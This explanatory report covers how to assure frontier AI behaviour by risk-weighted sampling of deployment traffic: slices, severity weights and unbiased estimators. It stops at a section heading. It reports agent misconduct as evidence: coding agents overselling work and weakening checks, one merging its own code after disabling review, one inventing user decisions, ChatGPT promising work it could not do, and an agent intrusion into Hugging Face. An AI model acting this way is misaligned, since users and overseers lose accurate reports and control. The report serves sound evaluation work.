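# Assuring frontier AI behaviour by risk-weighted sampling

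## What is sampling-based assurance?

Sampling-based assurance is a method for supporting claims about how an AI system behaves in use. An evaluator examines a sample of what the system does, counts the failures, and uses the count to estimate how much harm the system may be doing in all the cases that nobody reads. In the risk-weighted version, the evaluator puts more effort into the kinds of use where a failure would do more damage. Most of the interest is in *frontier* AI, which *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines as general-purpose models and systems no more than a year behind the state of the art.

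Sampling is needed because AI systems handle so many messages. By mid-2025, people were sending ChatGPT more than 2.5 billion messages a day, according to the United Nations University's *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT*. ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users then. *The Work Now Within Reach* (Friar, 2026) reports that OpenAI's products now reach more than a billion. Even a very large study, OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT*, covered only 1.5 million conversations, a small fraction of one day's traffic.

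At these volumes, even a tiny failure rate means regular failures. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful output, which yield one harmful output a day on average. At 2.5 billion messages a day, the same rate would yield about 2,500. A small trial would probably miss the problem, since 10,000 interactions at that rate have only about a 1% chance of including a failure. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes this danger, in which a model answers safely throughout a small beta test but reveals dangerous information once billions of requests come in.

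### From the population to the claim

The basic unit of sampling-based assurance is the *interaction*, which is either one model response in its context or one complete run of an agent (an AI system that carries out a task through a series of actions, such as editing files or browsing the web). The unit has to be the response rather than the prompt because a model can answer the same prompt differently each time. Angell and colleagues put 313 harmful requests to several small models. With its randomness switched off, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of them. When the researchers switched randomness on and drew 10,000 answers per request, the model gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of the requests.

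The *population* is all the interactions the evaluator wants to draw a conclusion about, for instance everything a model did for its users in March. *Statistics in the Age of AI* (2026) treats the choice of question and target population as part of the statistical method, and warns of "target substitution", in which an analyst replaces a difficult question with one that is easier to compute but different in substance. An example is measuring a chatbot's score on medical exam questions to find out how often it gives patients dangerous advice.

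Evaluators can rarely sample from the whole population. The part they can sample from is called the *sampling frame*. For most experiments in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) used ChatGPT conversations from users who allow OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. They excluded temporary chats, employee and Enterprise traffic, conversations with file attachments, API traffic and all traffic from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. They say their estimates best represent this filtered traffic. Outsiders usually have a much poorer frame, because user conversations are private and, as OpenAI concedes on its alignment blog, labs usually cannot share them. A larger sample from the same frame still omits whatever the frame excludes, so extending a result beyond the frame requires a separate argument that behaviour there is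 similar.

A *slice* is a defined part of the population, such as health advice or coding with tool access. A *failure* is an interaction in which the model behaves in a way the evaluator has defined in advance as unacceptable, and the *failure rate* is the share of a slice's interactions that are failures. *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation* (Kawano, Li and Parker, 2026) divides deployed traffic into slices, which it calls "domains", the term used in survey statistics. It treats each slice as having a true average, fixed by the interactions that took place. A complete review would reveal that average, and a sample gives an estimate of it with less work.

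A sample is a good substitute for the full set of interactions only if it is selected by chance. Kawano and colleagues insist on a probability sample, in which every interaction has a known, nonzero chance of selection. The conversations that human reviewers see in day-to-day operation seldom qualify, because they were usually selected after a complaint or an automatic flag. To show the effect of such selection, the researchers used PRISM, a dataset in which users rated every response for satisfaction, so estimates can be checked against the true value. They drew samples that included responses users had rejected at about twice the rate of other responses, then analysed the samples as if they were random. The bias persisted as the samples grew, so extra data mostly increased confidence in a wrong estimate. The 95% intervals contained the true value much less than 95% of the time.

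A *judge*, either a person or an AI model, then decides whether each sampled interaction is a failure. A sampled interaction together with its verdict is a *review*. The judging rule has to stay fixed for results to be comparable. Williams and colleagues, for example, freeze the instructions for their AI judge before a model's release and run the same procedure on real traffic afterwards. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, argues that a harm rate is not a property of the model, because changing how the evaluator elicits the behaviour, the scoring rule, the threat considered or the sampling changes the rate even when the model stays the same.

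An AI judge could perhaps read everything in the frame, but assurance would still require sampling. The judge's verdicts contain errors, and someone has to measure those errors by comparing a sample of the verdicts with better judgements.

The evaluator uses the reviews to estimate the failure rate and compute an *upper bound*, the highest failure rate still compatible with the sample at a stated confidence (95% unless otherwise stated). Suppose that 1,000 random reviews of one slice contain two failures. The estimate is 0.2% and the upper bound is about 0.63%. If the true rate were higher than that, a sample of this size would contain two or fewer failures less than 5% of the time.

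The last step is the claim, for example that fewer than 1% of March's interactions in the slice were failures. *Assurance* is justified confidence in such a claim, together with the conditions on which it rests. Safety engineers often lay these out in an assurance case, which *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2021) describes as a structured way of organising arguments and evidence. The conditions can expire. Brundage and colleagues point out that an audit conclusion may become misleading within days or weeks as models, the software around them and users' habits change, and they want findings to lapse automatically when a key assumption no longer holds. (They also grade the confidence that an audit can give, on a scale of four AI Assurance Levels.)

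How much argument a claim needs depends on the period it covers. Kaur asks for a large enough sample, test inputs that represent deployment, and results that generalise beyond the test inputs. For a claim about last month's traffic, a probability sample from a complete frame is representative, and little generalisation is needed because the sample comes from the interactions the claim covers. Representativeness and generalisation are much harder to establish for claims about next month or about an unreleased model. Alex Mallen of the nonprofit Redwood Research was presumably thinking of tests for such claims when he said, in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, that it is very difficult to ensure that results are informative outside the specific settings of the test.

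### Finding, estimating and assuring

People examine AI behaviour to find failures, estimate how often they occur, or support a claim that risk is below a limit. These aims require different samples and calculations, and people can easily cite a result obtained for one aim as if it served another.

Engineers looking for failures would study the two found in 1,000 reviews and try to fix the cause, whereas estimation uses them to calculate a failure rate of 0.2%. If the developer wants to claim that the rate is below 0.5%, this sample does not support the claim, because the upper bound is 0.63% even though the estimate is under the limit. Two failures in 2,000 reviews would support it, because the upper bound would fall to about 0.31%.

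A tester who wants to find failures picks the inputs most likely to cause them, which makes the sample unsuitable for estimating how often failures occur in ordinary use. Williams and colleagues measured this problem using OpenAI's "Challenging Prompts" tests, which consist of real prompts that made earlier models misbehave. For kinds of misbehaviour whose real frequency changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next, the tests correctly predicted the direction of the change in 54% of cases, little better than chance. New responses generated for a representative sample of conversations got the direction right 92% of the time. Adversarial tests are still worth running because they reach situations that a representative sample would almost never contain, but this result is a reason not to use them to estimate frequencies.

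Software engineers have made a version of this distinction for decades. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou et al., 2025), a paper on autonomous vehicles, describes the two traditional kinds of testing as *debug testing*, which looks for defects to fix, and *acceptance testing*, which builds confidence for deployment. Acceptance testing depends on the *operational profile*, the probability distribution of inputs in actual use, which debug testing typically ignores. The number of bugs found is therefore a poor guide to risk. The paper cites a study of large IBM systems in which more than 60% of the faults were "5,000-year bugs", each of which would cause a failure about once in 5,000 years of operation. Fixing hundreds of those could leave users hardly any safer. The paper also notes that the two kinds of testing overlap. Random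 testing under the operational profile sometimes finds important bugs more efficiently than a directed search, and tests organised by category can yield a reliability estimate if the tester knows how often each category occurs in use. Estimation by slices uses category-based tests in this way.

Sampling can refute a developer's claim that "the model never does this", but no number of clean results can establish it. Kaur notes that one reproduced harmful output is strong evidence that the model can produce it, whereas a clean test is almost as likely from a model that can produce the output as from one that cannot. Sampling can test a claim such as "the model does this less than once in 1,000 interactions", though for very low rates the number of reviews needed soon becomes impractical.

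The method descends from financial auditing, election auditing and software reliability testing. Financial auditors have long drawn records with probability proportional to their monetary value (monetary unit sampling is the best-known form). Shekhar, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Risk-limiting Financial Audits via Weighted Sampling without Replacement*, use weighted draws to estimate what fraction of the money in a set of transactions is misstated. In election auditing, Hall, Miratrix and colleagues (2009), in *Implementing Risk-Limiting Post-Election Audits in California*, report four pilots of a *risk-limiting* audit, which guarantees a large chance of a full hand count whenever the reported outcome is wrong. Earlier election auditors chose a sample large enough to probably catch at least one error if the outcome were wrong, but the paper explains that this was the wrong aim for paper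 ballots, where a few harmless discrepancies are nearly inevitable. Software reliability testing contributed the practice of dividing a program's inputs into subdomains and assigning each its probability in use, which *Collective Risk Minimization via a Bayesian Model for Statistical Software Testing* (2020) outlines. Election auditors with weak evidence can go on to count every ballot, and the full count is right by definition. Evaluators, however, cannot check all of a frontier model's traffic, so when their evidence is weak they must enlarge the sample or else weaken or withdraw the claim.

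### Total risk

Failure rates in different slices are not directly comparable, because a clumsy answer about a film and a working recipe for a pathogen each count as one failure. The remedy is to give each slice a *severity*, the harm assigned to one failure in that slice on a common scale. *Total risk* is then

$$R = \sum_i N_i \, s_i \, p_i$$

where, for slice $i$, $N_i$ is the number of interactions, $s_i$ the severity and $p_i$ the failure rate. $N_i p_i$ is the number of failures in the slice, and multiplying by $s_i$ turns that number into harm. The evaluator knows or chooses $N_i$ and $s_i$ beforehand. Only $p_i$ has to come from the sample. It helps to group the other two into an *exposure weight*, $N_i s_i$, which is the harm the slice would produce if every interaction in it failed.

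The following example is invented. A model handles 100 million interactions a month, in four slices.

| Slice (invented example) | Interactions a month | Share of traffic | Severity | Exposure weight | Share of exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General chat | 90,000,000 | 90% | 1 | 90 million | 15.8% |
| Health and emotional advice | 9,000,000 | 9% | 20 | 180 million | 31.7% |
| Coding agents with tool access | 990,000 | 0.99% | 200 | 198 million | 34.9% |
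| Requests touching dangerous biology or cyberattack | 10,000 | 0.01% | 10,000 | 100 million | 17.6% |
| Total | 100,000,000 | 100% | | 568 million | 100% |

In this invented system, dangerous requests make up 0.01% of the traffic but 17.6% of the exposure, slightly more than general chat, which makes up 90% of the traffic. If the failure rate were one in a million in every slice, there would be about 100 failures a month, 90 of them in general chat, and total risk would be 568 units. The dangerous slice would contribute 100 of those units, even though it would fail on average only once in 100 months, or a little over eight years. An evaluator could therefore read all of a typical month's logs without finding a failure from that slice.

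*Coverage* measures how much of a system the evaluator has examined. It is the share of total exposure weight in slices from which the evaluator drew a usable sample. If privacy rules or a shortage of qualified judges prevented the evaluator from drawing a usable sample from the dangerous slice, coverage would be only 82.4%, even though the remaining slices would hold 99.99% of the interactions.

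The formula makes strong simplifications. It treats every failure in a slice as equally bad, and ten failures as exactly ten times as bad as one, whether they occur separately over a year or all in one afternoon. Failures could realistically cluster like that when they have a *common cause*, one defect or event that produces failures in several slices at once. The severities are also judgements. The last slice's 17.6% share of the exposure depends directly on treating one failure there as being as bad as 10,000 in general chat, and nothing in the traffic establishes that number.

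## How is deployment behaviour divided into slices and weighted by risk?

An evaluator can sample only recorded interactions, so the first step is to establish which records exist, who holds them and who may read them. If the records available to the evaluator leave out the dangerous interactions, careful slicing and weighting cannot correct for the omission.

### Records, gaps and readers

For a consumer chatbot, the developer usually keeps the conversations, and researchers may study those that users' privacy settings allow. Sheahan (*Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, 2026) used AI models to search ChatGPT's traffic for misbehaviour within that limit. People who ask about an illness or a crime probably have more reason than most to opt out. If so, the sampling frame contains too few sensitive conversations.

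Businesses often use a model through an API, which lets their own software send it requests. Some have contracts under which the developer does not retain their prompts or the model's answers, so only the customer could supply a sample. If a model's weights are downloadable, anyone can run it on their own hardware, and the developer receives no record of what it does there. An evaluator can test such a model but cannot sample its deployment unless the people running it share their logs.

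Developers also use their own models, often for months before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that some of the most severe loss-of-control risks may arise during this internal use, for instance if a model sabotages the training of its successor. It also raises the question of whether a company's monitors cover all of its deployments, and therefore whether the sampling frame is complete. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues write that internal deployments face limited external oversight, and want companies to disclose how they use these models as well as what the models can do. Without usage figures, outsiders cannot estimate the size of the internal slice.

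The choice of frame can change the answer by more than a factor of ten. Transluce's *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* used an AI judge to look for two behaviours in about 8,600 recorded coding-agent sessions, some from the public dataset SWE-chat and some from the research lab's own work. *Overselling* means giving the user a misleadingly good picture of the work, such as reporting that tests passed when nobody ran them. *Monitor evasion* means weakening a check on the work without the user's permission.

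| Share of sessions | SWE-chat | Transluce's own sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor evasion, any | 14.7% | 0.7% |
| Monitor evasion, severe | 1.9% | 0.0% |
| Overselling, any | 34.7% | 5.7% |
| Overselling, severe | 1.8% | 0.1% |

The same judge applied the same written rules to both sources, yet monitor evasion was about 21 times as common in SWE-chat. Differences in tasks, models and working habits could all contribute to this gap. Pooling the two sources would give a severe monitor-evasion rate of about 1.1%, but that number mostly reflects how many sessions came from each source. Neither 1.9% nor 1.1% is an estimate for coding agents in general.

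Outsiders depend on the access a developer grants, which varied widely in 2026. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, used only Anthropic's own report. Reviewers who have only a developer's report can criticise its reasoning but cannot draw a sample. Earlier that year, four developers gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw written reasoning, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*.

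In October METR proposed a method for assessing the alignment of a developer's AI agents, which would give assessors much wider access. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) quotes METR as saying that independent experimenters should ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions, including training code and the company's simulation tools. Anthropic has granted much of this access. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that the six have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic may ask METR to remove customer data from what it publishes, but cannot block publication.

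OpenAI's terms, announced in November for METR and three other assessors, are narrower, and the company acknowledged that they fall short of METR's proposal. Thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes OpenAI's examples of what assessors may see: model checkpoints, source code, training and evaluation data, monitoring systems, documentation and conversations with staff. Customers' conversations are not among them. Apollo Research, one of the four assessors, will see behaviours that OpenAI's monitors flagged, which are useful for finding failures but are not a random sample.

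For sampling, access to code may be more useful than a batch of transcripts, because the code shows which deployments write logs and which filters discard records. Investigators can rarely read everything. After an OpenAI agent broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face in July, three outside researchers had six days on site to investigate. Mother Jones reports that they had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's.

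### Describing traffic that nobody reads

Privacy also limits what people inside the company can see, so they need a way to learn what the traffic contains without reading users' conversations. Anthropic built a system for this called Clio, described by Tamkin, McCain and colleagues in *Clio* (2024). An AI model reads each conversation and describes a few of its attributes, such as the task the user wanted done. Software converts each description into a list of numbers, so that similar descriptions lie close together, and groups neighbouring descriptions into clusters. A model then gives each cluster a title and a summary, having been told to leave out private details, and arranges the clusters from broad to specific. Clusters below a minimum size are discarded, and another model checks the remaining summaries for identifying details. Analysts see the summaries and the cluster sizes. On artificial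 conversations with known topics, Clio recovered the mix of topics with 94% accuracy.

Cluster sizes are a reasonable source for $N_i$, the number of interactions in a slice, as long as the slice is large. Removing clusters below a minimum size protects individuals, but it also removes rare uses. In the invented example, one interaction in 10,000 is a request touching on dangerous biology or cyberattack. A random sample of 100,000 interactions would include about ten of these requests, probably scattered over several topics. Analysts could miss all ten, even though such requests account for 17.6% of the exposure.

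More recent systems cluster what the model did wrong as well as what users asked for. In Sheahan's work at OpenAI, AI judges look for conversations where the user's mood worsens, judge whether ChatGPT caused it, and quote the evidence. Models then group these diagnoses into themes. One theme was false promises, where ChatGPT told users it was working in the background and gave delivery times for work it could not do. The method depends on capable judges. GPT-5 matched human experts' labels better than o3 did, and o3 did better than o1. Sheahan concludes that models only a year older were not good enough for this kind of audit.

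### What counts as one interaction

An evaluator can divide the same log into responses, conversations, agent runs or accounts, and the failure rate depends on which unit they choose. Suppose that 0.1% of responses are failures and every conversation contains 20 responses. If failures are independent, $1 - 0.999^{20}$, or about 2%, of conversations contain at least one. If every response in an affected conversation fails, 0.1% of conversations contain a failure. In general, with $k$ responses in each conversation and a failure rate of $q$ per response, the share of conversations with at least one failure lies between $q$ and $kq$. A developer could therefore truthfully report a failure rate below 1% per response when more than 1% of conversations contain a failure.

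Volume, severity and failure rate must all use the same unit. If an evaluator assigns severity to a complete agent run but counts every tool call as an interaction, one run with 30 bad tool calls counts as 30 failed runs.

The right unit to judge usually depends on how the harm occurs. A wrong fact about a film does its damage in one response, but the damage an agent does depends on its whole sequence of actions, so Transluce judged each complete session by its worst moment. In one session, an agent removed the review requirement from a protected code branch, merged its own unreviewed work and then put the requirement back. The session counts as a failure even though the final settings look normal. Longer sessions give an agent more opportunities to fail, so the failure rate per session also depends on how long people let their agents run.

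Even when the unit is a single response, the judge may need the rest of the conversation. Sheahan describes a user who asked for a spreadsheet macro in ambiguous terms and received one that deleted entire rows. The mistake became clear only when the user ran the macro and reported that all the data was gone. In another conversation, ChatGPT ended eight consecutive replies with the same offer of further help, which would not be a problem in any one reply on its own.

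Some failures are visible only across accounts. With Clio, Anthropic found a network of automated accounts using similar prompts to produce spam for search engines, although no single conversation broke the rules. An evaluator who samples individual conversations would pass each one and miss the network.

Sessions from one user tend to resemble each other, so a sample with many sessions per user carries less information than the same number of sessions from unrelated users. A confidence interval that ignores this is too narrow. In SWE-chat, one user's sessions contained 41 of the severe monitor-evasion cases, almost half the total. If those 41 sessions had been clean, the rate would have been about 1.1% instead of 1.9%. Transluce suggests that this user's projects may have had unusually explicit rules about code review, which gave the agents more rules to break.

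In the user's case, the severe rate also depends on which sessions are counted, because many coding sessions have no checks for an agent to evade. If half of the SWE-chat sessions had checks (an assumption for illustration), the severe rate would be about 3.8% of those sessions. It is legitimate to calculate the rate over all sessions or only over those with checks, but an evaluator who multiplies the higher rate by the total number of sessions will double the estimated harm.

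### Where the slices come from

Slices have to describe situations that the evaluator can recognise before judging what the model did, so they cannot be categories of failure. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, for instance, lists kinds of misbehaviour that OpenAI tests for, including bypassing explicit restrictions, misleading users and carrying out unauthorised requests from other agents. To sample from "interactions in which the model misled the user", an evaluator would already have to have judged them. "Coding sessions with access to a production server" is a usable slice, since the evaluator can tell from the log whether a session had that access. Within a slice, the evaluator can still record different kinds of failure and give each its own severity.

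An evaluator can start from hazards, listing the ways a system could do serious harm and defining a slice around each. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) notes that a growing number of published harm taxonomies can help, as can guidance that the US standards agency NIST organises by sector and use. But it finds that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people might misuse their systems.

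Qi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Benchmark Islands*, propose dividing the situations an agent can face into slices by task, tools, length of interaction, environmental stress, social sensitivity and severity of consequences. For each slice, they would estimate separately how often it occurs and how much harm a failure there would do. A single "priority" score would hide whether a slice ranks high because it is common or because it is dangerous. But six dimensions with four levels each give 4,096 slices, so even 10,000 reviews would average fewer than three per slice. In practice, an evaluator has to merge most slices and keep separate those that differ a lot in severity or probably differ a lot in failure rate.

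Slices found in the data can reveal a problem that nobody thought to list, but they depend on whatever signal drew attention to it. Sheahan found that conversations in which the user's mood deteriorated were about twice as likely to contain violations of OpenAI's published rules for its models. These conversations are a good place to look for violations, but sampling only from them would give a poor estimate of how common violations are overall. If the user's mood deteriorated in one conversation in ten, and those conversations had twice the violation rate of the rest, they would contain only about 18% of all conversations with violations.

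In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used privacy-preserving automated methods to search about 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations for "disempowerment potential". A conversation has this potential if it could leave a user with distorted beliefs about reality, with value judgements that are not really their own, or acting against their own values. Severe potential for distorted beliefs appeared in roughly one conversation in 1,300, for distorted value judgements in one in 2,100, and for distorted actions in one in 6,000. These are rates of potential harm, since a transcript seldom shows what the person did afterwards. Users tended to rate conversations with disempowerment potential more favourably than others, so a search that starts from conversations users disliked would tend to miss them.

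The same study is a good argument for slicing. A random sample of 1,000 conversations has about a 46% chance of containing no severe case of distorted beliefs. The rates were substantially higher in conversations about personal matters such as relationships and lifestyle, so an evaluator can put those in a separate slice and sample them more heavily.

Evaluators should probably define slices for known hazards first, then cluster the remaining traffic, and keep one slice for whatever fits nowhere else. They should then freeze the definitions and estimate failure rates from fresh data. Some of the failures that make a cluster stand out are there by chance, so a rate computed from the same conversations will tend to be too high.

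#### Overlaps and misfiled interactions

The formula for total risk requires every interaction to belong to exactly one slice, but some interactions fit several, such as a request about cyberattacks sent to a coding agent. A simple rule is to assign each interaction to the most severe slice it fits. If an overlap is large, or if the model behaves differently there than in either of the overlapping slices, the overlap should be a separate slice.

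Filing requests by the wrong rule can understate total exposure. Suppose that in the invented example 2,000 of the 10,000 dangerous requests come through coding agents. If they were filed under coding agents, each would have a severity of 200 instead of 10,000. Total exposure would drop from 568 million to 548.4 million even though the model's behaviour had not changed.

A program has to sort traffic this large into slices, and rare slices are very sensitive to its mistakes. In the invented example, a classifier that catches 90% of the dangerous requests and wrongly flags only 0.1% of everything else would flag 9,000 real cases and about 100,000 harmless ones. The slice would appear to be eleven times its true size, and its apparent exposure weight would be almost 1.1 billion, more than all the true exposure in the system. The evaluator can correct this by checking a random sample of the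 flagged interactions to estimate what share belongs in the slice. The 1,000 missed requests are harder to find because they are scattered among 99.9 million other interactions.

### From volume to weight

Exposure weight combines volume and severity. An evaluator could also multiply it by a guess at the failure rate to forecast the harm in each slice. That forecast sounds like a better guide to where reviews should go. The table below adds invented guesses at the failure rate to the invented example.

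| Slice (invented example) | Exposure weight | Guessed failure rate | Forecast harm | Share of forecast | Share of exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General chat | 90 million | 1% | 900,000 | 15.6% | 15.8% |
| Health and emotional advice | 180 million | 0.5% | 900,000 | 15.6% | 31.7% |
| Coding agents with tool access | 198 million | 2% | 3,960,000 | 68.6% | 34.9% |
| Requests touching dangerous biology or cyberattack | 100 million | 0.01% | 10,000 | 0.2% | 17.6% |

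The problem is the last row, where the slice gets almost no weight because the evaluator believes the model's safeguards against dangerous requests work very well. Dividing 5,000 reviews in proportion to the forecast would give this slice about nine. If the evaluator is wrong and the true failure rate is 1%, the slice would cause a million units of harm a month, more than the forecast for general chat. Nine reviews would have only about a 9% chance of finding even one failure. Dividing the reviews in proportion to exposure would give the slice about 880, which would almost certainly reveal the problem.

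Exposure weight doesn't include a guess at how often a slice fails, so misplaced confidence in the safeguards cannot lower it. This wastes some effort, because it gives two slices of equal exposure the same priority even when good earlier samples show that one fails a hundred times as often as the other. A guess based on such samples can improve how reviews are divided, but it should not be able to reduce a dangerous slice's share to nearly zero.

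Exposure shares match the shares of actual risk only if every slice has the same failure rate, so they are not a forecast of where the harm is. Qi and colleagues draw a similar distinction between weights proportional to how often each situation occurs, which give an estimate of average behaviour, and weights that put extra emphasis on high-consequence situations, which give a risk-aware assessment.

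### Where severities come from

Most published severity scales are unsuitable for multiplication. Sheahan's judges score misbehaviour from 0 to 7, and OpenAI checked the scores against human experts' labels. The scores can be used to rank cases, but nobody established that a 6 is twice as bad as a 3. Transluce uses only two levels, and a session counts as severe if either its consequences were serious or the agent's conduct was flagrant. In one case an agent invented sixteen user decisions and saved them in a file for other agents to follow. This counts as severe under the judge's rules because of the conduct, although the user noticed and the practical damage was small. A weight for harm should not include flagrant conduct, though such conduct may be an excellent warning sign about a model.

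Qi and colleagues do add up their severity scores, which range from 1 to 5 for each test scenario. Their risk-weighted failure score is the total severity of the failed scenarios divided by the total severity of all scenarios. Qwen3-8B, a small model, failed four of 24 scenarios (16.7%), which accounted for 17 of the 81 severity points (21%). The weighting made little difference, and it seldom could on a scale this short, because the most severe failure counts only five times as much as the least severe. If the four slices of the invented example had severities of 1, 2, 4 and 5 instead of 1, 20, 200 and 10,000, the dangerous slice's share of exposure would fall from 17.6% to less than 0.05%.

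A scale whose values will be multiplied must express ratios. An evaluator can get these by asking experts how many bad failures in general chat would be as bad as one failure in the slice being rated. Their answers often differ by factors of ten, so it makes sense to combine them with a geometric mean, which keeps the largest answer from dominating. For example, answers of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 have a geometric mean of 10,000 and an ordinary average of 37,000.

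The experts also need to consider the average harm of a failure, which can be far from the harm of a typical one. Suppose that 999 out of 1,000 failures in a slice do 10 units of harm, because the person asking is only curious, and the remaining one does 10 million. The average is about 10,010. An expert who pictures a typical failure would answer 10, which is too low by a factor of about a thousand.

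Errors of this size matter a great deal. The next table changes only the severity of the last slice in the invented example.

| Severity of one dangerous failure (invented example) | Exposure weight of the slice | Total exposure | Slice's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 million | 478 million | 2.1% |
| 10,000 | 100 million | 568 million | 17.6% |
| 100,000 | 1,000 million | 1,468 million | 68.1% |

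Raising the severity tenfold increases the slice's share of exposure from 17.6% to about 68%. If the evaluator could not sample this slice, the coverage of the other three would fall from 82.4% to about 32%. More reviews would not reduce this uncertainty, because reviews measure failure rates and the disagreement is about harm. An honest evaluator would set the severities before seeing any results, then report total risk under the low, high and preferred sets. Multiplying every severity by the same number leaves each slice's share unchanged, so evaluators who disagree can concentrate on the ratios between severities.

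### One scale or several limits

People dispute whether these ratios mean anything, because some harms differ in kind as well as in size. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) defines the severity of an event in which people lose control of an AI system by how many people it affects and how badly. It treats persistence, the difficulty of stopping the harm once it starts, as a separate dimension. A single severity number has to combine both, and it is not obvious how many people's brief suffering equals one person's irreversible loss.

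Severity scales that combine deaths and money can be arbitrary. Semafor's *Trump eyes more AI restrictions following OpenAI’s model going rogue* reports on an MIT survey of 272 experts in which "catastrophic" meant a million deaths, $100 billion in losses or harm on the scale of civilisation. That is a sensible threshold for serious concern, but as a severity score it would imply a value of $100,000 per life. US regulators commonly use more than $10 million when they weigh the costs and benefits of safety rules.

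The more practical objection to a single total is that it allows trades nobody would accept. In the invented example, lowering the failure rate in general chat from 1% to 0.9% removes 90,000 units of harm a month, and nine more failures in the dangerous slice add the same amount. A developer could therefore report that total risk had not changed if general chat improved slightly while the chatbot gave out nine more recipes for a pathogen.

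Qi and colleagues avoid this by not using one score for every context. They report reliability, robustness, safety, social and ethical behaviour, and operational soundness separately, and combine them only for a user with known priorities. Their results show that systems with similar combined scores can fail in different ways. Llama-3.1-70B and GPT-oss-20B had risk-weighted failure scores of 0.407 and 0.418, but Llama passed all of the robustness tests and only 14% of the safety tests, while GPT-oss passed 60% of the robustness tests and 36% of the safety tests. Most of the robustness tests hid malicious instructions in documents or tool outputs, and the safety tests concerned actions such as disclosing confidential data. When the researchers added the same two safeguards to both systems, Llama's score fell to 0.115 and GPT-oss's to 0.014.

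The usual alternative is to set a separate limit for each kind of harm. A developer might promise fewer than one failure in 10,000 dangerous requests and fewer than one in 100 health conversations, where doing better on one does not make up for missing the other. Ziosi and colleagues give an example of a safety goal in this style, "no single failure shall cause loss of life". Each limit needs enough reviews of its own to support it, which can be a very large number for rare and severe failures. Setting limits also still requires comparing harms, because someone has to decide why one slice may fail a hundred times as often as another, and that involves judging how much worse failures in the stricter slice are.

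A common scale for harms seems hard to avoid when an evaluator divides 5,000 reviews among unlike slices, since any division implies a judgement about their relative importance. The case for using that scale to decide whether a system is acceptable is much weaker, because less clumsy chat could then offset more pathogen recipes. Separate limits for the gravest harms prevent this, and a shared scale can still be used for milder harms, where most people would accept some offsetting.

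## How should the sample be drawn?

Suppose the evaluator of the invented system can carry out 10,000 reviews for the month. Sampling in proportion to volume puts 9,000 reviews in general chat, 900 in health and emotional advice, 99 in coding agents and one in dangerous requests. If the model failed on 0.1% of dangerous requests, that one review would have a 99.9% chance of showing no failure, and the evaluator would know almost nothing about a category with 17.6% of the exposure. Sampling in proportion to exposure weight puts 1,584 reviews in general chat, 3,169 in health and emotional advice, 3,486 in coding agents and 1,761 in dangerous requests.

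The exposure-weighted sample deliberately over-represents dangerous requests, which are about 1,761 times as common in it as in the traffic. The raw share of failures in the sample is therefore a poor guide to how often the model fails in use. The evaluator can correct for this if a random process picked the interactions and the evaluator knows the probability it gave each one.

### Inclusion probabilities

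An interaction's *inclusion probability* is its chance of entering the sample. If the evaluator draws $n_i$ reviews at random from a slice of $N_i$ interactions, each has a probability of $n_i / N_i$. The standard way to use these probabilities is the *Horvitz–Thompson estimator*, which Horvitz and Thompson published in 1952. Applied to total risk, it is

$$\hat R = \sum_{j \in \text{sample}} \frac{s_j \, y_j}{\pi_j}$$

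where, for reviewed interaction $j$, $s_j$ is the severity, $\pi_j$ the inclusion probability, and $y_j$ is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. An interaction with a 1-in-284 chance of selection stands for 284 interactions, so a failure there counts 284 times.

| Slice (invented example) | Reviews by volume | Units added per failure found | Reviews by exposure | Chance of selection | Units added per failure found |
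|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General chat | 9,000 | 10,000 | 1,584 | 1 in 56,800 | 56,800 |
| Health and emotional advice | 900 | 200,000 | 3,169 | 1 in 2,840 | 56,800 |
| Coding agents with tool access | 99 | 2 million | 3,486 | 1 in 284 | 56,800 |
| Requests touching dangerous biology or cyberattack | 1 | 100 million | 1,761 | 1 in 5.68 | 56,800 |

Under exposure weighting, the chance of selection is proportional to severity, so the two cancel in the risk estimate. Every failure adds 568 million / 10,000 = 56,800 units to estimated total risk, whichever slice it came from. The evaluator can multiply the number of failures by 56,800, so 38 failures would give an estimate of about 2.16 million units.

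The estimator is right on average because a failing interaction enters the sample with probability $\pi_j$ and adds $s_j / \pi_j$ when it does, so its average contribution is $s_j$, the harm it did. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* that the estimator is right on average for any division into slices and any allocation with at least one review in each. The guarantee fails if a slice has no reviews, because its failures can never enter the sum.

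Being right on average is a weak property, though, because the volume sample has it too. Its estimate for the dangerous slice is either zero or 100 million units, when the true figure at a 0.1% failure rate is 100,000. These estimates average out to the true figure over thousands of repetitions, but the evaluator draws only one sample.

### Neyman allocation

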